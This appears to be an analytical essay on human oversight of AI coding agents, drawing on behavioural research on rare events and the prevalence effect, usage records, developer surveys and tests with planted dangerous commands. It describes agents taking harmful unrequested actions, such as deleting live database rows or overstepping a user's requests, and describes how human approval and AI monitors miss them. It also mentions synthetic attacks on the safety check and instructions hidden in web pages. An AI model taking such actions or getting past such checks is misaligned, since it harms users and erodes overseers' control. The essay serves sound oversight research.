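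Later work suggests that knowing the odds is often not enough to make people avoid a rare loss. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021), groups of four people played a game repeatedly after having all the odds explained to them. A safe option paid 0 points as long as nobody in the group chose a reckless one. A third option paid 2 points 90% of the time and lost 19 points the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.1. It was worse on average than the safe option whatever the other players did, yet players chose it 62% of the time and the safe option only 22%.

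When the game had no third option, 91% of choices were reckless, but this is weaker evidence about how people respond to rare events. In this game, once another player is reckless, being safe loses more on average than being reckless, so a player who weighed every probability correctly might also have chosen to be reckless.

Information can lose its influence as people gain experience. Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, had people run a simulated computer system over many rounds, in which they could pay for an update that removed the risk of a security failure that would lose them 100 points. People who learned that automatic updates existed made fewer updates themselves, but this difference disappeared with experience.

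One explanation is that people remember many past experiences but base each choice on a small sample of them. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small samples assumption* reports that models built on this idea won a series of competitions to predict people's choices. If that is right, long experience doesn't solve the problem. If a tool fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who has used it 10,000 times but recalls only seven of those uses has only a 0.7% chance of recalling a failure.

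Plonsky and colleagues point out that relying on so few memories can be a sophisticated strategy when the environment has patterns, because the few most similar past cases may then be the best guide. They also report that people who sample first and then make a single choice, as the Haifa students did, are sometimes more sensitive to rare, extreme results. But following a safety rule every day is more like making the same choice repeatedly.

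Neglecting rare events can lead to too much checking as well as too little. *Click or Skip* (Roth and colleagues, 2016) reports four laboratory experiments on decisions to check, and contrasts people who don't read the terms and conditions with people who check their phones while driving. Both groups do what works out best most of the time. Reading the terms usually gains nothing, though it occasionally saves money, and looking at the phone usually gains a little, though it occasionally causes a crash.

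### Safety devices and near misses

The best-known example from outside the laboratory involves car radios. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid more for a radio with a front panel they could remove to deter thieves. After two weeks, most had stopped removing it. Plonsky and colleagues, who retell this from a 2006 article by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues, say the owners behaved as if they believed "it won't happen to me".

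The owners cannot have learned much about theft in two weeks. Fourteen nights without a theft rule out only a risk above about 19% a night, and hardly any buyer can have feared a risk that high. They did learn how annoying it is to carry a radio panel around. Stopping may have been sensible if the nuisance was worse than they had expected, so the example does not prove that they were wrong, but it does show that most users of a safety device can give it up within days without having learned much about the danger. Plonsky and colleagues also cite evidence that workers often fail to wear protective gear even when they think the risk is higher than it is, which is hard to explain by a lack of information.

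Near misses, in which a hazard was present and only luck prevented harm, could partly make up for the lack of failures to learn from. Suppose there are one failure and ten near misses in every 1,000 uses. A person with 200 uses would then encounter two near misses on average, and only about 13% of these people would encounter none. People who counted near misses as warnings would learn about the hazard much faster than people who waited for an accident.

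Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people tend to count near misses, in which luck prevents a failure, as successes. In one of their experiments, participants judged the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version and only the outcome differed, but participants rated the manager much better if the mission had escaped failure by luck than if it had failed. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who knew that the rover had already come through such weather unharmed were more willing to drive on.

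The rover's survival might reasonably have reassured someone who distrusted the stated odds, at least somewhat. That does not justify the ratings of the manager, since participants knew both the manager's decision and its outcome. In a workplace, people would also learn the wrong lesson from such ratings, because a manager who skips a precaution keeps a good reputation if no failure follows.

### Burned once

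Experience can also make people too careful. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who abandon a new process because it went badly at first. Once they stop, they get no more results that could show they were just unlucky. But someone who starts out too optimistic keeps going, and may learn from later results that they were wrong.

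Suppose letting an agent work unattended is worthwhile overall, despite a 2% chance of a serious failure on each task. A thousand developers try it, and each permanently goes back to approving every action after one failure. After 50 tasks, about 636 have gone back. A developer whose agent failed on the fifth task has seen a failure rate of 20%, and all 636 have seen a rate of at least the true 2%. The remaining 364 have seen no failures.

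So the developers who gave up mostly think the practice is more dangerous than it is, and those who continued have no experience of its dangers. Anyone who later studies experienced users of unattended agents will find only the 364 who continued. This selection effect can arise even if all the developers started out equally skilled and cautious. If most developers who routinely approve everything do so because of one bad experience, their practice is also weak evidence that approval is necessary.

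People can learn that a precaution is excessive when following it shows them whether the danger was real. A nurse who checks the patient after every alarm finds out how many alarms were false, and can become less cautious as a result. A team that never lets an agent touch its live database learns nothing about what the agent would have done there. I therefore worry more about excessive caution in rules that forbid something than in rules that require people to check.

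### From gambles to professional work

The Haifa students could not have become skilled at avoiding losses, because nothing about a button showed whether the next press would bring one. Professionals often do have such signs, like the cues learned by the nurses who recognized infections early. Experiments with unmarked buttons could not have revealed that kind of learning, because they show what people do when they have only frequencies to go on. Their results apply well to hazards that arrive without warning but poorly to hazards that an expert can see coming.

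The students also had less at stake, since losing 32 points cost them 64 cents. A serious accident at work is far more memorable, and people also hear about accidents from colleagues, in training and in the news. All this should make professionals more attentive to rare failures than students are. But Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less. A workplace accident may be hundreds of times rarer, so rare that a person never has one even in a long career.

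There is a little field evidence that small, frequent inconveniences matter as much outside the laboratory as in it. At one nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic, Plonsky and colleagues found that use of a contact-tracing app more than tripled once the app also saved employees a little time each day, and stayed high for at least four weeks. This suggests making a worthwhile check convenient before taking its unpopularity as evidence that people don't need it. Penalizing the shortcut is less reliable. *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which people chose between a safe option and two risky ones. A moderate tax on the more attractive risky option made their choices safer, but a high tax made them less safe.

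An experienced user's habit deserves trust if the user has probably met the hazard several times, learned of it quickly each time, and could connect it with something visible beforehand. Users who skip the check must also still be able to learn what it would have found, and the tool must still behave as it did when the habit formed. As a rough guide, if the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate is 3, the user has a 95% chance of having seen at least one failure.

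Some of the problems developers see when supervising coding agents meet these conditions. Within a few hundred sessions, a developer will have many times seen an agent misread a request, break a test or get stuck, usually within minutes of the mistake. Developers therefore probably have a good sense of when to step in for these problems. Leaked passwords and subtle security holes meet none of the conditions. A developer with a thousand sessions may know little more about them than a beginner, and even one who knows their true rate may stop noticing them because they are so rare.

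Practice with artificial cases could help. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched simulated outcomes one after another and then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A simulator can show a developer fifty leaked passwords in an afternoon. It would have to be realistic enough for the cues to carry over to real work, and it should not leave the developer thinking that leaks are common.

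## Usage records and surveys: developers supervising AI coding agents

Companies that run coding agents can log millions of sessions. These logs provide good counts of approvals and interruptions, but much less information about whether anyone stopped a harmful action.

### The February records

Anthropic's February 2026 figures on experience cover people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

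Even at a 9% interruption rate, about ten in eleven turns run without an interruption. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so there is often little time to step in. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

The caveats in Anthropic's footnote affect different parts of these figures. Manual approval was the default, so newcomers who had never opened the settings appear in the data as people who approve each action. Some of the rise in automatic approval could therefore be people discovering the setting.

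The caveat about harder tasks matters more for interruptions, because people in the same records interrupted more often when the task was complex. A user who moved on to harder work would therefore interrupt more without becoming more watchful. The agent also initiated some of the supervision by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions outnumbered people's interruptions.

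In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, human involvement falls as tasks get more complex. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

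The third caveat is that software is easy to test, which limits what the records can show about other professions. A lawyer, for example, can't run tests on an agent's contracts instead of reading them.

Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company concludes that its staff got better results while needing to step in less. That may well be right, but Anthropic interprets its other finding, that interruptions rise with experience, as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations are plausible, but if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, the number of interventions can't show how well people are supervising. Success at a task also doesn't rule out harm along the way, since an agent can fix the bug it was asked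 to fix and also delete somebody's data.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic's curves plot behaviour against the number of sessions a user has had, so the right end of each curve includes only people who kept using the tool. The article was published 152 days after the sign-up cutoff, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from typical new users from the start.

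A selection effect could produce the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, and 200 always use automatic approval while 800 never do. Perhaps the approval prompts annoy some people into leaving, so 40% of the first group stay but only 15% of the second.

| | Always auto-approve | Never auto-approve | Share who auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Users who stay | 80 | 120 | 40% |

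The share of users who approve automatically has doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The interruption figures could arise in the same way. If the 200 people who stay had always interrupted in 9% of turns, and the 800 who leave in 4%, the average would rise from 5% to 9% as the 800 left.

Anthropic thinks the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". People also leave gradually, however, so a smooth curve fits both explanations.

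Selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. To do so in the example, people who auto-approve would have to be 2.7 times as likely to stay as people who don't, which is a large difference. If they were only 1.5 times as likely, selection would raise the share from 20% to about 27%, and the rest of the rise would have to come from people changing their behavior. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents did say they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

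Anthropic could settle the matter by checking how often users who reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50. A rate of about 40% would mean that these users never changed and the rise is a selection effect, while a rate of about 20% would mean that they did change. The February article compares users by how many sessions they have had and reports no analysis of this kind, although Anthropic can link one user's sessions over time. The analysis would also have to allow for new models, because a user's 750th session usually comes months after the first and with a better agent. Comparing people who joined in different months but used the same model would help separate the effect of experience from that of better models.

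Outside researchers could do this work too. In a pilot, Anthropic analyzed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic chose the period so that METR could compare usage before and after a new model's release. To separate learning from selection, the sample would need to cover each user's whole history, not just scattered conversations.

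Experienced users may also bring different tasks, which is a selection effect even if nobody leaves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and uses an AI model's ratings of how well each user seemed to know the subject. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for a novice's, a ratio of 2.4. But after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-level scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% over all four steps. Most of the original gap was therefore associated with other differences between the sessions.

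That scale measures knowledge of the subject, not time spent with the tool, so the same treatment might shrink the February gap by more or by less. The ratings also cannot show whether experts are better at checking, because the model based them partly on what the user asked the agent to verify.

### Longer turns and more interruptions

Even if the same people interrupt more as they gain experience, they may not be watching more closely. The interruption rate is measured per turn, and turns can get longer, which leaves more time to interrupt each one.

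Suppose a user is equally likely to interrupt at every action the agent takes, and that this adds up to a 5% chance of at least one interruption over a turn of ten actions. If the user then gives the agent work that takes twenty actions per turn, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The rate per turn nearly doubles, although the user is no more likely to interrupt at any given action. If turns were 2.4 times as long, as in the comparison of experts and novices, the rate would reach about 11.6%, so an observed rise from 5% to 9% would mean that people interrupted slightly less often per action.

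Switching to automatic approval can also by itself make users interrupt more. Someone who sees a prompt before each action can stop an unwanted one by answering no, so they have less need to interrupt. Under automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. A user who used to refuse two actions a day and now interrupts twice a day is recorded as interrupting more, although they catch no more than before.

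Counting interruptions per action, or per minute of the agent's work, would avoid the first problem. Adding refusals to interruptions would avoid the second. Neither measure would show how many interruptions stopped something harmful. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed, though some of those corrections may have done so.

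### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

In the records that Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent asked them to approve before it went ahead. So users do not simply accept whatever the agent proposes.

Whether users neglect the prompts is less clear. They can object to a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as a clumsy approach or a misunderstood request, so even fully attentive users might reject far more plans than commands. Users might also be dividing their effort skillfully, since reviewing one plan can correct hours of work and most commands are routine, such as listing files. A user with limited attention might do well to focus mostly on the plan, provided that the agent then follows it and that any danger is visible in it.

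The approval rate has apparently risen. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. This could be because better agents make fewer bad requests, or because of what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Both rates exclude actions for which users have turned off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules have nearly the same effect because they allow, for instance, anything run through the programming language Python. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands,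 and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

These settings are better evidence than the approval rate, because they show which actions a user has decided not to look at. Someone who has learned to tell harmless actions from risky ones should write narrow rules, such as one that allows only the project's own tests. A rule that allows all Python would allow a script that wipes the disk as well as one that runs the tests. So most of these rules do not look like they were written by people sorting actions by risk. Some users may instead have limited the risk by running the agent only in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can do little damage, which makes a broad rule sensible. The settings figures do not show how many users do this.

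Anthropic compared harm under two kinds of oversight, manual approval and review by a second AI model. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, judging how severe any harmful action was and whether the user had asked for it. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with AI review.

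This comparison is closer to what a regulator needs than any count of clicks, but it also has a selection problem, because it uses only sessions that the safety system flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with 63 seriously harmful ones in each. If the system flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two kinds of oversight were equally safe. Comparing all sessions, or a random sample of them, would avoid this problem. The comparison also concerns a machine reviewer and leaves out people who let the agent run and watch it themselves, the kind of oversight that Anthropic's February argument to policymakers was about.

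### What developers report about their own checking

If experienced users replace approvals with other forms of oversight, the people who approve most loosely should rely more on those other forms. Usage records rarely show them, because a developer can read code or set up backups outside the agent, but researchers can ask about them in a survey.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how they review an agent's code and how often they approve its actions without close review. 64% of respondents often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or outside services.

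Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code is not enough to catch every harmful action, because an agent can read a password file or delete a customer's data and still hand over flawless code. However, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what has changed, reported approving four of the seven types of action more carefully, including destructive commands.

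Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave the agent in 11 kinds of work with how they approved the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The study found no link between autonomy and safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, in any of 110 combinations. This counts against the idea that experienced users replace close approval with safeguards. They may still replace it with watching the agent work. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but Wu and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether these are the people who approve more loosely.

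The developers who watch their agents seem to look mainly for problems other than risky commands. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. Either way, these developers mostly get practice in keeping the agent on task.

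Developers who knew about the dangers tended to supervise agents less closely. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. People who use agents a lot might both hear about more incidents and approve more loosely, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long respondents had used agents. Some developers may also have learned of an incident because they approved actions loosely.

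The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported looser approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. If this were skilled adaptation, they would be expected to report stricter approval, unless their workplaces have other protections, such as separate test systems, that make a careless approval harmless.

These findings are self-reported, and respondents may mean different things by "close review". A developer who knows how an attacker can hide instructions in a web page may have a strict standard and so admit more readily to falling short of it, while someone who has never heard of such attacks may count a glance at the command as a close review. This could explain part of the gap between 70% and 43%. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, since it can be reasonable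 for familiar or low-risk actions. Their sample also leaves out developers who had given up on agents, so the selection problem applies here too.

The developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues described their own oversight more favorably. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A skilled user would do both. But only 47.7% believed they generally read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve them by default.

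Firm rules also depend on attention, because developers must notice when a request would break them. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, about a fifth often approved requests to read sensitive files without looking closely.

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 practitioners, and the interviews help explain their warning about repeated approvals. One developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver something and decided to read none of it. A system that learned from the second developer's approvals would treat them as evidence that the developer was happy with every action, when the developer was only in a hurry. Regulators who infer what oversight people need from approval records could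 make the same mistake.

### Heavy users as models

Experienced users are still worth studying closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and deliberately chose heavy users. They argue that such users understand the technology's limits better than most, meet new problems early and can help model best practices. If even they find something difficult, less experienced users will probably find it harder.

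The interviews support part of this argument because they revealed oversight that a count of approvals and interruptions would miss. Developers wrote standing instructions for the agent and listed things it must never delete. They drafted plans with it and discussed the details. They also broke large jobs into small pieces to make each one easy to test and to limit how far a mistake could spread. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely to itself, because it made inconsistent technical decisions in different parts of a project. Other users could reasonably copy these habits, which grew out of failures the developers had seen themselves.

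The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the tasks were small and finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the period that Anthropic's February figures cover, and agents have since taken on longer work. Still, the finding fits poorly with the idea that experience leads people to monitor agents during a run, since these experienced developers worked mainly before and after the agent ran.

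To review the finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working in an area they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. They leave open which ones are worth adopting. Skimming can work for an expert who knows what odd code looks like. The value of relying on tests depends on their quality, and some of the developers had the agent write the tests too, so one misunderstanding could end up in both the code and the test. The trust in plans makes the high rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because users may examine a plan carefully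 and then assume that the agent followed it.

Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest behavior to defend as a skill. Skilled adaptation depends on experience, and these developers checked less because they had none in the area. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The feature worked, but the interviews could not measure how often this kind of trust leads to failure.

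Relying on agents may also erode the skill that makes experienced users worth copying. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they had not written was harder to understand and fix, even for a change as small as a font size. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation" that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. Neither the survey nor the interviews measured developers' skill over time, so this is a reasonable worry and not a finding. If it is right, today's experienced users are a doubtful guide for future ones. Most of them learned to program by writing code themselves, and people who learn with an agent from the start might adopt the same shortcuts without the knowledge that makes those shortcuts fairly safe.

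### Did agents change how developers review?

Surveys and interviews capture people at one moment. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) instead compared the behaviour of 669 developers in 103 software repositories (shared stores of a project's code) before and after agents arrived. Reviews of proposed changes became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which on its own looks like complacency.

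Awan then looked at 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity and found the same changes in reviewing. Whatever made reviews looser apparently affected developers generally, whether or not their repositories had agent activity.

The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group after some event and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group without the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average review time fell from 20 hours to 14 in repositories after agents arrived, and from 23 hours to 17 over the same period in repositories without agents. Both averages fell by 6 hours, so the estimated effect of agents is −6 − (−6) = 0 hours. If the average in the second group had fallen only from 23 hours to 21, the estimate would be −6 − (−2) = −4 hours.

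The two groups need not start at the same level, because the subtraction removes any fixed difference between them. This makes the method useful when people choose whether to adopt a tool. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if agents had never arrived. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they often check whether the groups were changing in parallel beforehand.

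The comparison also needs a second group that the event did not affect, and it may not have one. Developers can use a coding agent on their own computers and submit the work under their own names, so a repository with no visible agent activity may still contain much agent-written code. If agents had made reviewing less careful in both groups, the subtraction would cancel out a real effect. Awan's result is therefore evidence against the claim that visible adoption of agents made reviewers careless, but it does not rule out that agent use in general did.

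After the subtraction, descriptions of proposed changes were still 76.8% longer in repositories with agents, and all three measures of testing still showed some improvement, while coding effort stayed about the same. Awan concludes that developers did not reduce their effort when they worked with agents, and that they put more into documentation and testing. But agents can also write descriptions and tests, so longer descriptions don't necessarily mean that people put in more effort.

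For inferring good oversight from behaviour, the shift in both groups may matter more than the difference between them. Faster and more permissive reviewing across a whole trade could reflect normalization of deviance, or automatic tests that now catch what reviewers used to look for. Review speed cannot separate these explanations because both predict the same trend, but they differ on whether more defects get past the reviewers.

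Anthropic could apply the method to harm by studying its own change of default. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started with the second AI model reviewing actions, while Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. It could compare how the rate of serious unrequested harm changed in the two groups, counting all sessions and not only flagged ones. Enterprise customers surely differ from people on the cheaper plans, but that would bias the estimate only if the two groups' rates of harm were already changing differently.

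## Tests with planted hazards

A 97% approval rate may reflect careful reviewing or none, and tracking the rate over time doesn't show which. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people repeatedly judged code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over that period, so reviewers had apparently not become more lenient in general. The paper plausibly interprets the pattern as habituation, but teams may also have learned to give agents only the work they do well, and nobody knew which changes were actually bad.

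A planted hazard removes this ambiguity. The experimenters know that the request is harmful, so they can count every approval as a miss.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test before changing Claude Code's default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew this was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

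Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The company's automated check, the second AI model that now reviews actions by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points either way.

The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed, so both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Commands that were hard for the check to catch were apparently hard for people too. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

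Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Complacency would predict this drop, but selection could also contribute, because testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue explains only a small part of the approvals. If testers had kept up their early refusal rate throughout, about 179 of them would have refused and the other 874 would still have approved.

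The testers were not protecting their own code, so they had little reason to spend time on checks, as the cost formula in the earlier example implies. Developers working on their own projects might well look harder. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them look harder than they otherwise would have. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people who know they are being observed tend to change how readily they report a target, in order to avoid mistakes.

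It is also unclear how much the testers resembled experienced users of agents. The article calls them professional testers, while Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers", and neither gives results by experience. Each person saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether about one tester in seven read every prompt or all of them read about one prompt in seven. If the careful testers were mostly experienced, the average would hide their skill, which is what matters here.

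Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it built the check and published the result in the announcement that made the check the default. An outside test gives some reassurance. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the check, 12% got through before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards, which is close to the 11% of dangerous commands that it missed in the experiment. But Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The check clearly does not block everything in normal use, since about 10% of sessions contained a block at Gusto, a customer that adopted it.

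The main gap for the dispute about oversight rules is that every tester used per-action approval. No group let the agent run while watching it, although experienced users had moved to that practice, according to the company's February article.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

The low detection rate is consistent with psychological research on visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern now called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of artificial baggage images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

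The effect can be larger when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Professional experience does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings. The experts missed 30% of the cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. They could evidently recognize many of the cancers they missed at work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for airport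 baggage screeners.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and partly because they get used to pressing the same key. Letting people correct their last answer reduced misses in some experiments, though it helped only marginally when the search was difficult. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on 60 people searching for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials. The wandering attention and the habit of pressing one key probably carry over to people reviewing a coding agent's commands, but the numbers don't carry over directly because reading a command is different from searching an image.

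Airports counter this by planting hazards during normal work. Under a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Planted targets can make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra trials, all with a T, into 250 ordinary ones, which raised the overall share of trials with a T to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments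 suggested that the improvement came from Ts seeming more common, not from feedback, and that it depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.

Planted prompts might therefore keep developers alert, but mainly to the kinds of danger that the prompts imitate. A company that planted them often would also no longer be measuring ordinary attention. Anthropic avoided that problem by planting only one per person. Planting is also not always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

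There is less evidence from real workplaces that detection falls during long monitoring sessions. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of such declines. Only four took place in real workplaces, and their results were mixed. One study of radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes. Another mixed simulated cases into the live air traffic data of 16 operators and found no decline. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment could therefore be smaller in real work, even if the overall detection rate stayed low.

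### When people expect hazards

People catch far more when hazards are common and they know to look for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were dangerous, and the average player missed a third of those.

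Players were much more likely to miss a dangerous command when the danger was less obvious. They missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands but 35.0% of those that tried to access files outside the task. They approved the most-missed command 64.7% of the time, although a log just above the prompt showed what it would do.

Some players caught more threats by blocking more commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one harmless command in five. Even a reviewer who blocked one harmless command in five would be far too suspicious for most real work. If one command in 10,000 were hazardous, that reviewer would block about 2,000 harmless commands for every hazard.

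When hazards are rare, a sensible reviewer should therefore demand stronger evidence before refusing a command. In the game, the odds were about 2 to 1 that a command was harmless. With one hazard in 10,000, they are 9,999 to 1, so if each kind of mistake is as harmful as before, the evidence of danger must be about 5,000 times as strong to justify a refusal. This could excuse a reviewer for approving a doubtful command, but not for failing to read a clearly dangerous one.

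Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped the request.

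| Test | Share of requests that were hazards | What people knew | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | One planted command per session | This was an evaluation, but not of what | 13.6% |
| Wauters's game | About 34% | Some commands were threats | About 66% |
| Yan's study, approving each action | 39% | They were supervising an assistant | 59.6% |

The three tests also used different people, stakes and hazards, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the base rate. Yan's second group suggests caution about crediting the base rate, because people there blocked no larger a share of hazards (53.9%) than the first group did, although hazards made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% in the first group. The share was higher because a model let 8 harmless actions through and asked people about only the other 10, including all 7 that went too far.

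The prompts described each action in plain words, so these people probably understood what they were approving and may have liked some of the suggestions. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. An unrequested action is not always harmful, so the approvals partly measure people's preferences.

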